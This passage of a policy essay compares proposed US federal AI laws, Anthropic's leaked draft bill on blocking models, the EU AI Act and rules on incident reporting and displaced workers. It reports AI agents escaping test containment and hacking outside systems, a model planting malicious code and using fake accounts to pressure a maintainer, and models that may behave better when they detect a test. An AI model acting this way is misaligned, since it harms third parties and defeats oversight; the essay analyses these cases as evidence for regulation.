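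A more serious gap is that a graduate who never gets an offer triggers no notice. The surveys and forecasts could still detect that she was not hired, which is a good reason to value the statistical parts of Title II above the notice, even though the notice attracts more attention.

Title II would give the Labor Department 12 months to study a Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program, modelled on earlier help for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, but it would not pay displaced workers anything. Congress would then have to pass another law and an agency would have to set up the programme. Regular unemployment benefits last at most 26 weeks in most states, so workers could use them up before the programme starts. It makes sense to gather data before spending heavily on a harm of unknown size, but Congress could also write the benefits into law now and have them start automatically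 when a chosen statistic reaches a set level. The United States already extends unemployment benefits this way when a state's unemployment rises far enough.

### Developing a model and using one

The draft would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, but would leave them free to regulate how people use the models. States could also keep general laws on civil rights, workplaces and privacy, and injured people could still bring product liability claims.

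Catastrophic risks tend to arise when AI is developed, and disruptive risks when it is used. For example, a model learns to explain nerve agents during training, whereas a clerk loses her job because an employer uses the model. Both patterns have exceptions, as the examples below show. The power grid rule is hypothetical, and the other examples are real.

| | State rule on development: displaced | State rule on use: kept |
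|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | California's SB 53, on frontier models | A rule that a person must approve any AI command to cut off part of the grid |
| Other harm | California's AB 2013, on summaries of training data | Connecticut's SB 5, on telling the state about AI-related layoffs |

The draft would replace some of these state laws more fully than others. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* describes the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", because similar federal duties would take over and state attorneys general could help enforce them. California's AB 2013 requires developers of every size to summarize their training data, but the draft would require reports only from frontier developers. Voluntary federal standards would replace the part of another California law that requires large AI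 companies to watermark the images, sound and video their systems generate. Californians would therefore keep most of their protection against catastrophe but less of their protection against ordinary harms.

Scenario D also falls on both sides of the division. A lasting takeover depends partly on how police and soldiers use AI, so a state law limiting its own police's use of AI surveillance would regulate use and could remain in force.

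Some laws cover both the development and the use of AI. A state that forbids employers to use biased hiring software is regulating use, but if it requires the developer to test for bias before release, a court could see the law as regulating development. The Future of Privacy Forum gives a similar example of a chatbot law that requires a company to change how it trains its model.

Other federal proposals draw the boundary elsewhere. A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws would have covered both the use and the development of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill. The National Law Review reported that a later White House framework would bar states from regulating AI development. Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposal, described in Mondaq's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, would instead displace state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk,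 which bases the boundary directly on the kind of harm.

Preemption of state laws may be the draft's biggest obstacle to winning support from people who care about safety. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its "sweeping preemption" made it harmful overall as written. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The three-year limit reduces the harm a mistake could do, since states could legislate again if Congress didn't renew the ban.

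### What survived in the FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the catastrophic-risk part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. One cosponsor, Erin Houchin, argued for the bill in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) by saying that an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment.

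The bill keeps the provisions for published frameworks, model reports, incident reports, independent audits and fines of up to $1 million a day, but drops the titles on work, cybersecurity and research. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute analysis, speculates that the sponsors had included those titles mainly to win votes. If so, they treated help for displaced workers as negotiable and dropped it when catastrophic risk became urgent enough to attract support on its own.

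Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes three tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold must publish model reports and report incidents, whatever their revenue. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending must retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment. According to the Canary Institute's analysis, about five companies fall in this tier.

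Under the June draft, a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could have trained a frontier model without having to report to the government. The new bill closes this gap by counting spending as well as revenue. It also shortens the usual deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours. Large developers would have to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. This matters because companies often use their strongest models internally for some time before releasing them to the public.

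The text from the U.S. House of Representatives also gives verifiers a reason to be careful, because a verifier can lose its licence if models it has approved turn out to be inadequately protected. The exception is when the verifier identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to implement. Verifiers might hesitate to take on the riskiest companies without this exception, but it might also lead them to recommend every precaution they can think of so that they have a defence later.

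The bill's lack of protection for whistleblowers weakens the catastrophic-risk rules themselves, although members of the public can report incidents in confidence. An engineer could lose her job for telling the government that her employer had hidden a model's escape. California's whistleblower rules would probably survive, because the bill's preemption covers only transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports, but they wouldn't help an engineer in a state without such rules.

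That narrower preemption is better for states that want to regulate other harms, and it seems to leave AB 2013 alone. But unlike the ban in the draft, it has no expiry date. The Canary Institute warns that a court might strike down the federal transparency duties on free speech grounds while leaving the ban on state laws in force. The bill doesn't make the ban depend on those duties. The institute also notes that the bill gives its new office no money and no power to demand documents. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, which currently gets $15 million.

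The U.S. House of Representatives referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its science committee. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models. On September 16, Rep. Lori Trahan urged House leaders to act (*Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). A day later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor.

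Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) says that Democrats will then control both chambers and that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

### Paying for lost work

Other proposals would give displaced workers money instead of information. Wage insurance is the most modest. If somebody loses a job and takes a worse-paid one, the government temporarily covers part of the difference in pay. The United States had a small version for workers over 50 who lost their jobs to trade. It paid half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years, to people earning less than $50,000 in their new job. In 2016, President Obama proposed a similar benefit for workers of any age.

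If the 57-year-old bookkeeper in scenario A went from $70,000 a year to $48,000, half the difference would be $11,000, so she would reach the $10,000 limit before the end of the first year. If all five million displaced workers found lower-paid jobs and drew the maximum, the total cost would be $50 billion, a seventh of the pay they had lost in a single year.

The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied the trade programme by comparing workers just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner, and the economists estimated that the programme paid for itself. That result may not carry over to AI, because wage insurance compensates people for lower pay in a new job, so it only helps those who find one. It also does nothing for graduates who have never had a job. Wage insurance is a good remedy for the early phase that Leicht describes,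 when displaced people can still move to other work, but a poor one for the later phase.

Larger benefits would require more tax revenue, but taxes on wages would bring in less as AI took over more work. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. At those rates, lower taxes alone may lead a firm to replace a clerk with software that is no better at the work. Raising taxes on capital and lowering them on labour would remove that incentive. But higher capital taxes could also discourage useful investment, and owners can move some kinds of capital abroad.

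Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, suggest that governments rely more on consumption taxes at first. If AI replaces labour, the owners of AI will still spend their profits, and governments can tax that spending. If AI systems eventually use most resources themselves to run and build more machines, taxes on human consumption will no longer raise enough, and governments will have to tax the systems directly.

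A 5% value-added tax with few exemptions would raise roughly $300 billion a year in the United States, based on Congressional Budget Office estimates. That is nearly as much as the $350 billion a year that workers lose in scenario A. However, poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so the tax would fall disproportionately on them unless the government returned some of the money to them.

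Shared ownership would give people a claim on AI profits whether or not they had lost a job. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a fund for this purpose in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land. He estimated that within a decade the fund could pay each of 250 million American adults about $13,500 a year. These payments would total about $3.4 trillion a year, more than a tenth of current US output. They depend on the growth Altman expects from AI, so they would be smallest if AI displaced workers without making the country much richer.

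All these plans are far more ambitious than Title II. Congress has shown more interest in narrower questions, such as tax breaks for data centres. Sen. Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) includes a bill on disclosing these tax breaks.

### Licences, pauses and treaties

Stronger proposals for catastrophic risk would limit what developers may build. Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it trains or releases a powerful model. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a system like this in 2023, to be run by an independent body. A Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (text archived by the Emerging Technology Observatory, 2024), would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office.

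The FRONTIER Act bars a large developer from operating a frontier model without a current registration statement on file, which covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. The rule is a little like a licence, but a company meets this requirement by filing the statement and paying the fee, however dangerous its model is. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking the safety rules.

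Licensing also requires someone competent to assess the models. Trahan's FAQ favours private verifiers, arguing that they can adapt faster than a federal regulator. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* replies that there is no private market for this work yet, so the government should do it at first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also sees advantages in government assessors, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover. It was commenting on a plan for compulsory CAISI evaluations before release. The plan would let a company go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so it would protect the public only if CAISI had enough staff to finish in time.

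Legislators have mostly avoided the stronger measures. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law. Lobbying may be part of the reason. Another reason is that a licensing office could wrongly refuse a safe model, which would hold back the model's benefits, and it would be hard to prove afterwards that the model had been safe.

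A pause would temporarily stop the development of stronger models. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but they did not. On METR's recent trend, time horizons roughly triple in six months, so a pause of that length today would give testers and hospitals considerable time to catch up. This would work only if most leading laboratories took part, and a company that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals.

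In September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois AI acts asked frontier laboratories to slow down together. Their letter (New York State Assembly, 2026) described coordinated efforts to pace development as "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". This suggests that the lawmakers think their own acts, the three strongest state AI laws, are probably not enough. Those acts mainly require companies to publish plans and report incidents. A voluntary agreement among competitors could raise antitrust problems, so the laboratories might need the government's help even if they were willing to slow down.

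A pause within one country would not stop developers elsewhere. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the US threshold for a frontier model. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners used them for. The proposal makes sense if superintelligence would probably kill everyone and testing can't make it safe. For anyone less certain of that, the treaty would mean giving up a great deal, because it would forbid new models much weaker than those already in use.

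The June draft's only international provisions are far milder. Under them, the United States would form coalitions with friendly governments on technical standards and share advice on cybersecurity. China could not join unless the US Trade Representative certified that it complied with world trade rules. Such a coalition might spread American standards, but it could not arrange a joint slowdown with China, which makes the best downloadable models.

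### Changing AI or changing society

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes policies that modify AI capabilities from policies that help society adapt to them. Capability-modifying policies, such as licences and pauses, affect what AI systems can do or who can get them. Adaptation policies, such as wage insurance, reduce the harm that a given capability does once it has spread to a given extent.

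They divide adaptation into avoiding the harmful use, defending against it when it happens, and remedying the damage afterwards. For the grid attack in scenario B, the threat of prison might deter some attackers, better-protected control systems might stop others, and spare transformers would shorten the blackout if an attack succeeded.

Society can also adapt to the layoffs in scenario A. Ending tax rules that favour software over staff would prevent some of them, retraining before a layoff would protect some workers, and wage insurance would compensate others.

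Bernardi and his co-authors argue that modifying capabilities isn't enough, because it gets harder as more developers can build powerful systems and it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They see adaptation as a complement to limits on AI.

On this view, the FRONTIER Act is less balanced than the June draft it came from, because it drops Title II and the cybersecurity title, which were mostly about adaptation. The bill's incident reports could still help hospitals and utilities prepare, but only if warnings reach them, and the bill treats most of the reports as confidential.

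### Where the two agendas help and hinder each other

Cyber defence is the clearest example of a policy that reduces both classes of risk. An existing law lets companies share information about threats without breaking antitrust rules, and the June draft would extend it until 2035. The draft would also pay for security work by the maintainers of critical open-source software, many of whom are volunteers, and require large developers to give these maintainers access to AI models for this work. Fixing a flaw in widely used software could prevent the deaths in scenario B, some of the thefts in scenario F and many ordinary ransomware attacks.

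Public expertise helps in a similar way. The draft would let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal scale and let the Labor Department hire up to 20 AI specialists. It would also fund prizes for better tests of which tasks AI can automate. Learning to test whether a model does an accountant's work reliably would help the government judge whether it could do a chemist's.

Both kinds of risk also call for investigators. The Canary Institute's analysis compares the FRONTIER Act with aviation, where one body collects confidential reports and another, the National Transportation Safety Board, can demand evidence after a crash. The United States tried something similar for computer security in 2022 with a Cyber Safety Review Board. The board had no power to compel evidence and no statute establishing it, and the government dissolved it in January 2025 while it was investigating a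 major breach of telephone companies. A permanent board could investigate both AI-assisted attacks and failures such as an automated benefits system wrongly cutting off thousands of claimants.

Some remedies for one class of risk make the other harder to manage. If governments paid for income support by taxing AI companies, they would have a financial interest in letting those companies grow. Under Altman's plan, voters would share that interest. Smith and co-authors report a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the days after the November midterms. If a safety order caused a lasting loss of that size, a 2.5% levy would raise $62.5 billion less each year, or $250 less for each adult. Politicians might hesitate to restrict a dangerous model if every voter received a smaller cheque as a result. Taxing consumption instead would weaken the link between the payments and AI companies'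 fortunes, but not remove it.

The conflict over access that Barak described also arises in the June draft. The draft would establish a national research resource to give universities and small companies computing power and data, which would spread both the gains from AI and the opportunities for misuse. Its help for software maintainers carries the same risk on a smaller scale, because a model that finds flaws for a maintainer can also find them for an attacker who has stolen the maintainer's password.

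## When should a government be able to stop an AI model?

Audits and incident reports protect the public only if someone can act on them. The US government has already forced a leading model out of use once, without a law written for the purpose. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter placing its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos, under export restrictions, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic cut off everyone's access to make sure it complied.

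*Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026) called the justification for the order questionable. Amazon researchers had found a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards that yielded information about security flaws, but one security executive thought this information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers. Frazier, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, also objected to the process. The public heard about the order from Anthropic instead of the government, hardly anyone had expected export law to apply to an AI model, and other companies with similar models had apparently received no such letter.

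Anthropic objected to the procedure but accepted that the government should have the power. It wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and it later drafted a bill that illustrates what it meant.

### From an evaluator's report to a court order

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft AI bill on October 16, 2026, and Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating the text in Congress, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Under the bill, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

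The figures match those in California's SB 53, which uses them to define the catastrophic risks a company must plan for. Anthropic's draft uses them to decide when the government may intervene, and it adds the word "imminent". The draft's list of causes also looks shorter than California's because, as reported, it omits chemical and nuclear weapons.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and other press accounts describe a process with four steps:

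1. A private evaluator registers with the Commerce Department and examines a developer's models. The developer can pay the evaluator, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result.
2. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk reports it to Commerce within 72 hours.
3. If Commerce wants to stop the model, it petitions a federal court and makes its own case that the model is dangerous.
4. A judge decides whether to block the model.

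Suppose an evaluator discovers on a Monday that a model already on sale can guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen. Commerce might not hear about it until Thursday. If its scientists then needed two weeks to prepare a case and the judge one week to decide, people could keep using the model for 24 days after the discovery. Most companies would probably withdraw such a model themselves, so the power matters most when a company disagrees with the evaluator.

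The word "imminent" may be a bigger obstacle than either number. In the pathogen example, nobody knows of anyone planning an attack. Commerce has a strong case if "imminent" means that an attack could begin as soon as somebody has access to the model, but if it means that an attack is about to happen, Commerce has no case until it finds an attacker. The wider meaning suits an engineered pandemic much better, because by the time officials can identify the attacker, it may be too late to stop the pathogen's release.

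### What the critics found wrong

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. A judge would have to decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. Judges often give some weight to an agency's technical findings, but under the bill Commerce would have to persuade a judge who may never have worked with an AI model.

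The judge would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, points out that the draft has no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. This criticism is partly unfair, since a judge would have to consider that harm to find an imminent risk of catastrophe. But a danger to 60 people and a danger to 20 million would both pass that threshold, and the draft would then require the judge to consider only the harm from blocking.

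A second complaint concerns the evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would license them, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available" as cheaply as possible. The ban on tying their pay to the result wouldn't prevent this, because a developer could hire a different evaluator the following year.

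In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) had warned of this problem, which it called "evaluator shopping". It suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and it also proposed exploring a licensing system. It is hard to see why the draft left these ideas out, since a careless evaluator weakens every later step by failing to find imminent risks that it would otherwise have to report.

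Critics also objected to the draft's effects on other authorities. It would displace state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models, though not laws on child safety or civil rights. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and bar any federal agency or official from suspending one outside the court process. Under the framework, Congress should displace state laws only after it creates a federal system at least as strong as the strongest measures the framework proposed. A system with self-certified evaluators doesn't clearly meet that condition.

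Hashim adds that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. With the state laws gone, only Congress could strengthen the rules. That would be a serious problem if models kept improving at their 2026 pace, because closing even a gap that everybody recognized would require a new federal law.

Hashim, one of the draft's critics, still considers it better than the FRONTIER Act on the security of AI companies. He also credits it with ways to handle containment failures and the risks of AI doing AI research. These additions are important because both dangers can arise inside a laboratory before anyone buys the model.

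### Anthropic's defence

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a public statement. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of it, with objections after each point. Cimino described the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas for a few congressional offices and said it didn't include everything the company wanted. He promised to revise the section on state laws so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model.

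He did not commit as firmly to changing the court or the thresholds. He defended a demanding legal test because the power to halt a model could be abused, but accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to look at them again.

Cimino compares the court process with how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz replies that the comparison supports faster action. Under US workplace safety law, the Labor Secretary can ask a court for a temporary order against an imminent danger, and the court can grant it without first notifying the employer. Mowshowitz thinks the government needs to be able to act at least that fast on AI, because some mistakes with it can't be undone.

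As a possible compromise, the framework would allow a provisional order in cases of imminent catastrophic risk. The order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. In the pathogen example, the government could stop the model on the day it received the report, and the company would get its hearing soon afterwards.

Anthropic has reasons to distrust officials with this power. A federal judge in California found that the Defense Department named the company a supply chain risk in retaliation for public criticism, not because of a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. But a divided appeals panel in Washington let the department exclude Claude models from its supply chain. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. The two decisions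 show why a company would want a judge to check the government's claims, even though it can't count on winning.

Cimino also said the draft wouldn't replace the government's national security powers or export controls. This is hard to reconcile with the reported ban on any other agency suspending a model. If export controls stay as they are, Commerce could send another letter like the one in June and avoid the new court process. If they don't, the government would lose the fastest tool it has used so far.

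Anthropic's public position has since moved further from the draft. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for stronger legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for evaluators inside AI companies and speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. Speed limits would apply while a company was building a model, so they could prevent some dangers that an order against a finished model would come too late to stop.

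### The European Commission can act first

In the European Union, an executive body makes the first decision. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

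Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. The article requires no minimum number of deaths, and a provider that disagrees can go to court afterwards.

| | US export restriction, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
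| Who decides first? | Commerce Department | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | European Commission |
| What justifies stopping a model? | No published test specific to AI models | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, from a listed cause | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| When can a court examine the decision? | Afterwards, if the company sues | Beforehand | Afterwards, if the company sues |

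The Commission may soon use some of these powers. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of December 4, 2026, wrote that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. An investigation could end without a fine or a restriction, so we can't yet tell from these plans how readily the Commission would stop a model.

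They may show a limit of the law, though. The Next Web reported in October, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If the lawyers are right, Europe can keep a finished product off its market but can't regulate the test in which an agent escapes. Even a complete ban on sales in Europe wouldn't stop a company from running the same model in its laboratory in California.

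### Two incidents and the duty to report

A government has to know that something has gone wrong before it can consider stopping a model. Two cases from 2026 show that whether it finds out can depend on how a reportable incident is defined.

In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's October account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, says no harm resulted. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

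The other case is OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had left a test environment that was supposed to contain them and broken into outside systems. In the British test, by contrast, the institute had chosen to give Mythos 5 internet access.

SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
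- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Under the first and third headings, a single injury can be enough to require a report. For ordinary misuse, the harm apparently has to come from a risk that meets the catastrophic threshold. So if a criminal used a fully obedient model to help kill 40 people, the developer might not have to report it under SB 53.

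By contrast, the June federal draft doesn't require actual harm, but it leaves out deception, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. The draft has the same reporting deadlines as SB 53, normally 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

| Rule | Mythos 5 in the UK test | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: report required? | Almost certainly not | Only if the agents deceived OpenAI in the way described above, or somebody was hurt |
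| June federal draft: report required? | Doubtful | Probably |
| Anthropic's draft bill: could a court block the model? | Probably not | Probably not, on what is public |

The British test falls outside SB 53 because it caused no injury and the model deceived an outsider, not Anthropic. It may also fall outside the federal draft, which would count a failed safety measure, because the cyber safeguards in this test were off and so didn't fail. OpenAI's case fits the federal draft better, because the agents got past the measures that should have contained them. Under SB 53, it would matter whether the agents had misled OpenAI or had only found a gap in its defences, even if the outside organizations suffered the same intrusion.

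Each definition therefore covers something the other omits. If a model deceived its developer's monitoring system but no safety measure counted as having failed, the developer might have to report it to California but not to the federal government. Adding California's deception rule to the federal draft would close that gap, and the duty to report would not depend on anyone being hurt.

Anthropic's framework would change California's definition only slightly. It would count any theft of model weights, even if nobody had been hurt, but would still require death or bodily injury when a developer lost control of a model. OpenAI's intrusion would remain hard to classify. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" has the same weakness, because it covers a single death or serious damage to property, whatever the cause, but not a near miss.

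Neither incident would easily meet Anthropic's standard for blocking a model. Malicious code in a popular program can reach everyone who installs it, so a successful attack like the one in the British test could plausibly do more than $1 billion of damage. However, the test used a model with its cyber safeguards off. Anthropic could argue that its customers couldn't do the same, and a judge would probably not see an imminent catastrophe.

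The evidence from the British test would also be difficult for a judge to assess. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested. They may be safer, or they may behave better when a scenario looks like a test. A judge who owed no deference to Commerce or the evaluator would have to choose between those explanations, which AI researchers find hard to separate.

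### What California has learned so far

A rule that waits for injuries fits SB 53 particularly poorly because one of the law's main purposes is to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the dilemma behind the law. If legislators act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, they leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose information that officials can check, so that later laws can rest on better evidence.

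In the year after California passed SB 53, several risks that had been hypothetical were documented. Ziosi and her co-authors point to models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. They want the state to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, to strengthen independent evaluation and to prepare for AI that automates its own development. Their work is mainly a guide to carrying out the law, so it gives more evidence about what the state still lacks than about whether the law has made models safer.

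Suppose agents escape from test environments 200 times without injuring anyone for every escape that injures somebody. If only escapes that cause injury had to be reported, officials would receive one report and have little idea how often containment fails. A rule covering every escape would give them 201 reports, and they could see which kinds of containment failed most often while the failures still did little harm.

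Chatbot users get around minor safeguards all the time, and a duty to report every such failure could make the few cases that matter hard to find. The Carnegie team lists how to sort incident reports among the choices that California still has to make. A workable rule might require a prompt report whenever a model acts against an outside system without permission, and only periodic totals for routine failures. This rule would cover both of the 2026 incidents.

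### How high should the threshold be?

A government should need much stronger evidence to halt an AI model than to require a report, because a halt can cut off millions of users. A two-week halt should still require less evidence than a permanent ban.

If switching off a leading model cost its developer and users $30 million a day, a ten-day halt would cost $300 million. If the feared harm were $1 billion, the minimum under Anthropic's draft, the halt would be worth its cost only if it had at least a 30% chance of preventing that harm. If the feared harm were $100 billion, a 0.3% chance would be enough. A judge who required the same degree of certainty in both cases would be either too quick to halt a model over the smaller harm or much too slow to halt one over the larger harm.

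Mowshowitz thinks complaints that the thresholds were too high were always valid. He says opponents of lower thresholds used to raise nightmare scenarios about what else might count, but the balance of power has changed and real incidents now serve as examples. Lowering the numbers alone would help only a little. Even with a threshold of five casualties or $100 million, neither 2026 case would clearly qualify, because the harder requirement is to show that the next incident is imminent. A government could instead treat a serious near miss as grounds for a short halt, during which the developer would have to show that it had fixed the problem. After OpenAI's intrusion, for example, such a rule could have kept the agents switched off until an outside evaluator had checked their containment.

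The case for a high threshold is strongest where the government itself is the danger. Officials who can switch off any model at will can also threaten a company that refuses to help them with surveillance or weapons. That would make the takeover in scenario D easier. Requiring officials to convince an independent judge offers some protection if the government still obeys its courts. This can work even if the judge rules after the halt begins, because a short order that expires by itself leaves officials little room for blackmail, particularly if they must apply the same test to every company's models.

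Another weakness of requiring "imminent" harm is that no definition of the word would cover slow harms such as the layoffs in scenario A. But blocking a model is usually the wrong remedy for them. If the government stopped one model to save clerks' jobs, employers could switch to a rival's, so officials would have to stop nearly every capable model to have much effect. A gradual loss of human control over institutions is harder to dismiss because it might become irreversible without ever looking imminent. But no order against one company's model would reverse it. Regular tests of whether a tax office or a hospital can still work without AI would be more useful.

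## Does concern about catastrophe crowd out concern about everyday harms?

When Representatives Obernolte and Trahan turned their June 2026 draft into the FRONTIER Act, they kept the rules on catastrophic risk and dropped the provisions on work. Critics of extinction warnings have feared something like this since at least 2023, arguing that talk of a future disaster draws attention away from the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, data theft and lost jobs.

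The claim has several versions, which need different evidence:

- *Public attention:* people who hear about extinction worry less about discrimination or layoffs.
- *Money:* funders spend on catastrophic risk what they would otherwise have spent on present harms.
- *Legislative time:* lawmakers work on bills about catastrophe instead of bills about everyday harms.
- *Industry influence:* the warnings make AI companies look powerful and expert, which attracts investment and gives them more say over the rules.

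Each version claims that concern about catastrophe causes a loss of concern about everyday harms. The risk of extinction may get a great deal of attention without taking any from everyday harms, especially if interest in AI as a whole is growing.

### From the pause letter to the warnings of 2026

The dispute became prominent with the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, replied that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms from these systems". They named worker exploitation, mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also objected to describing AI systems as powerful minds, arguing that responsibility belongs to the people who build the systems. Their complaint was therefore partly about blame, since companies may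 escape scrutiny for their current products if the public is focused on fear of a future machine.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The linguist Emily Bender responded that "AI bros" were shouting "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from their practices (Goudarzi, 2023). That June, the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* described two ways this distraction could happen. The image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race to develop it, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

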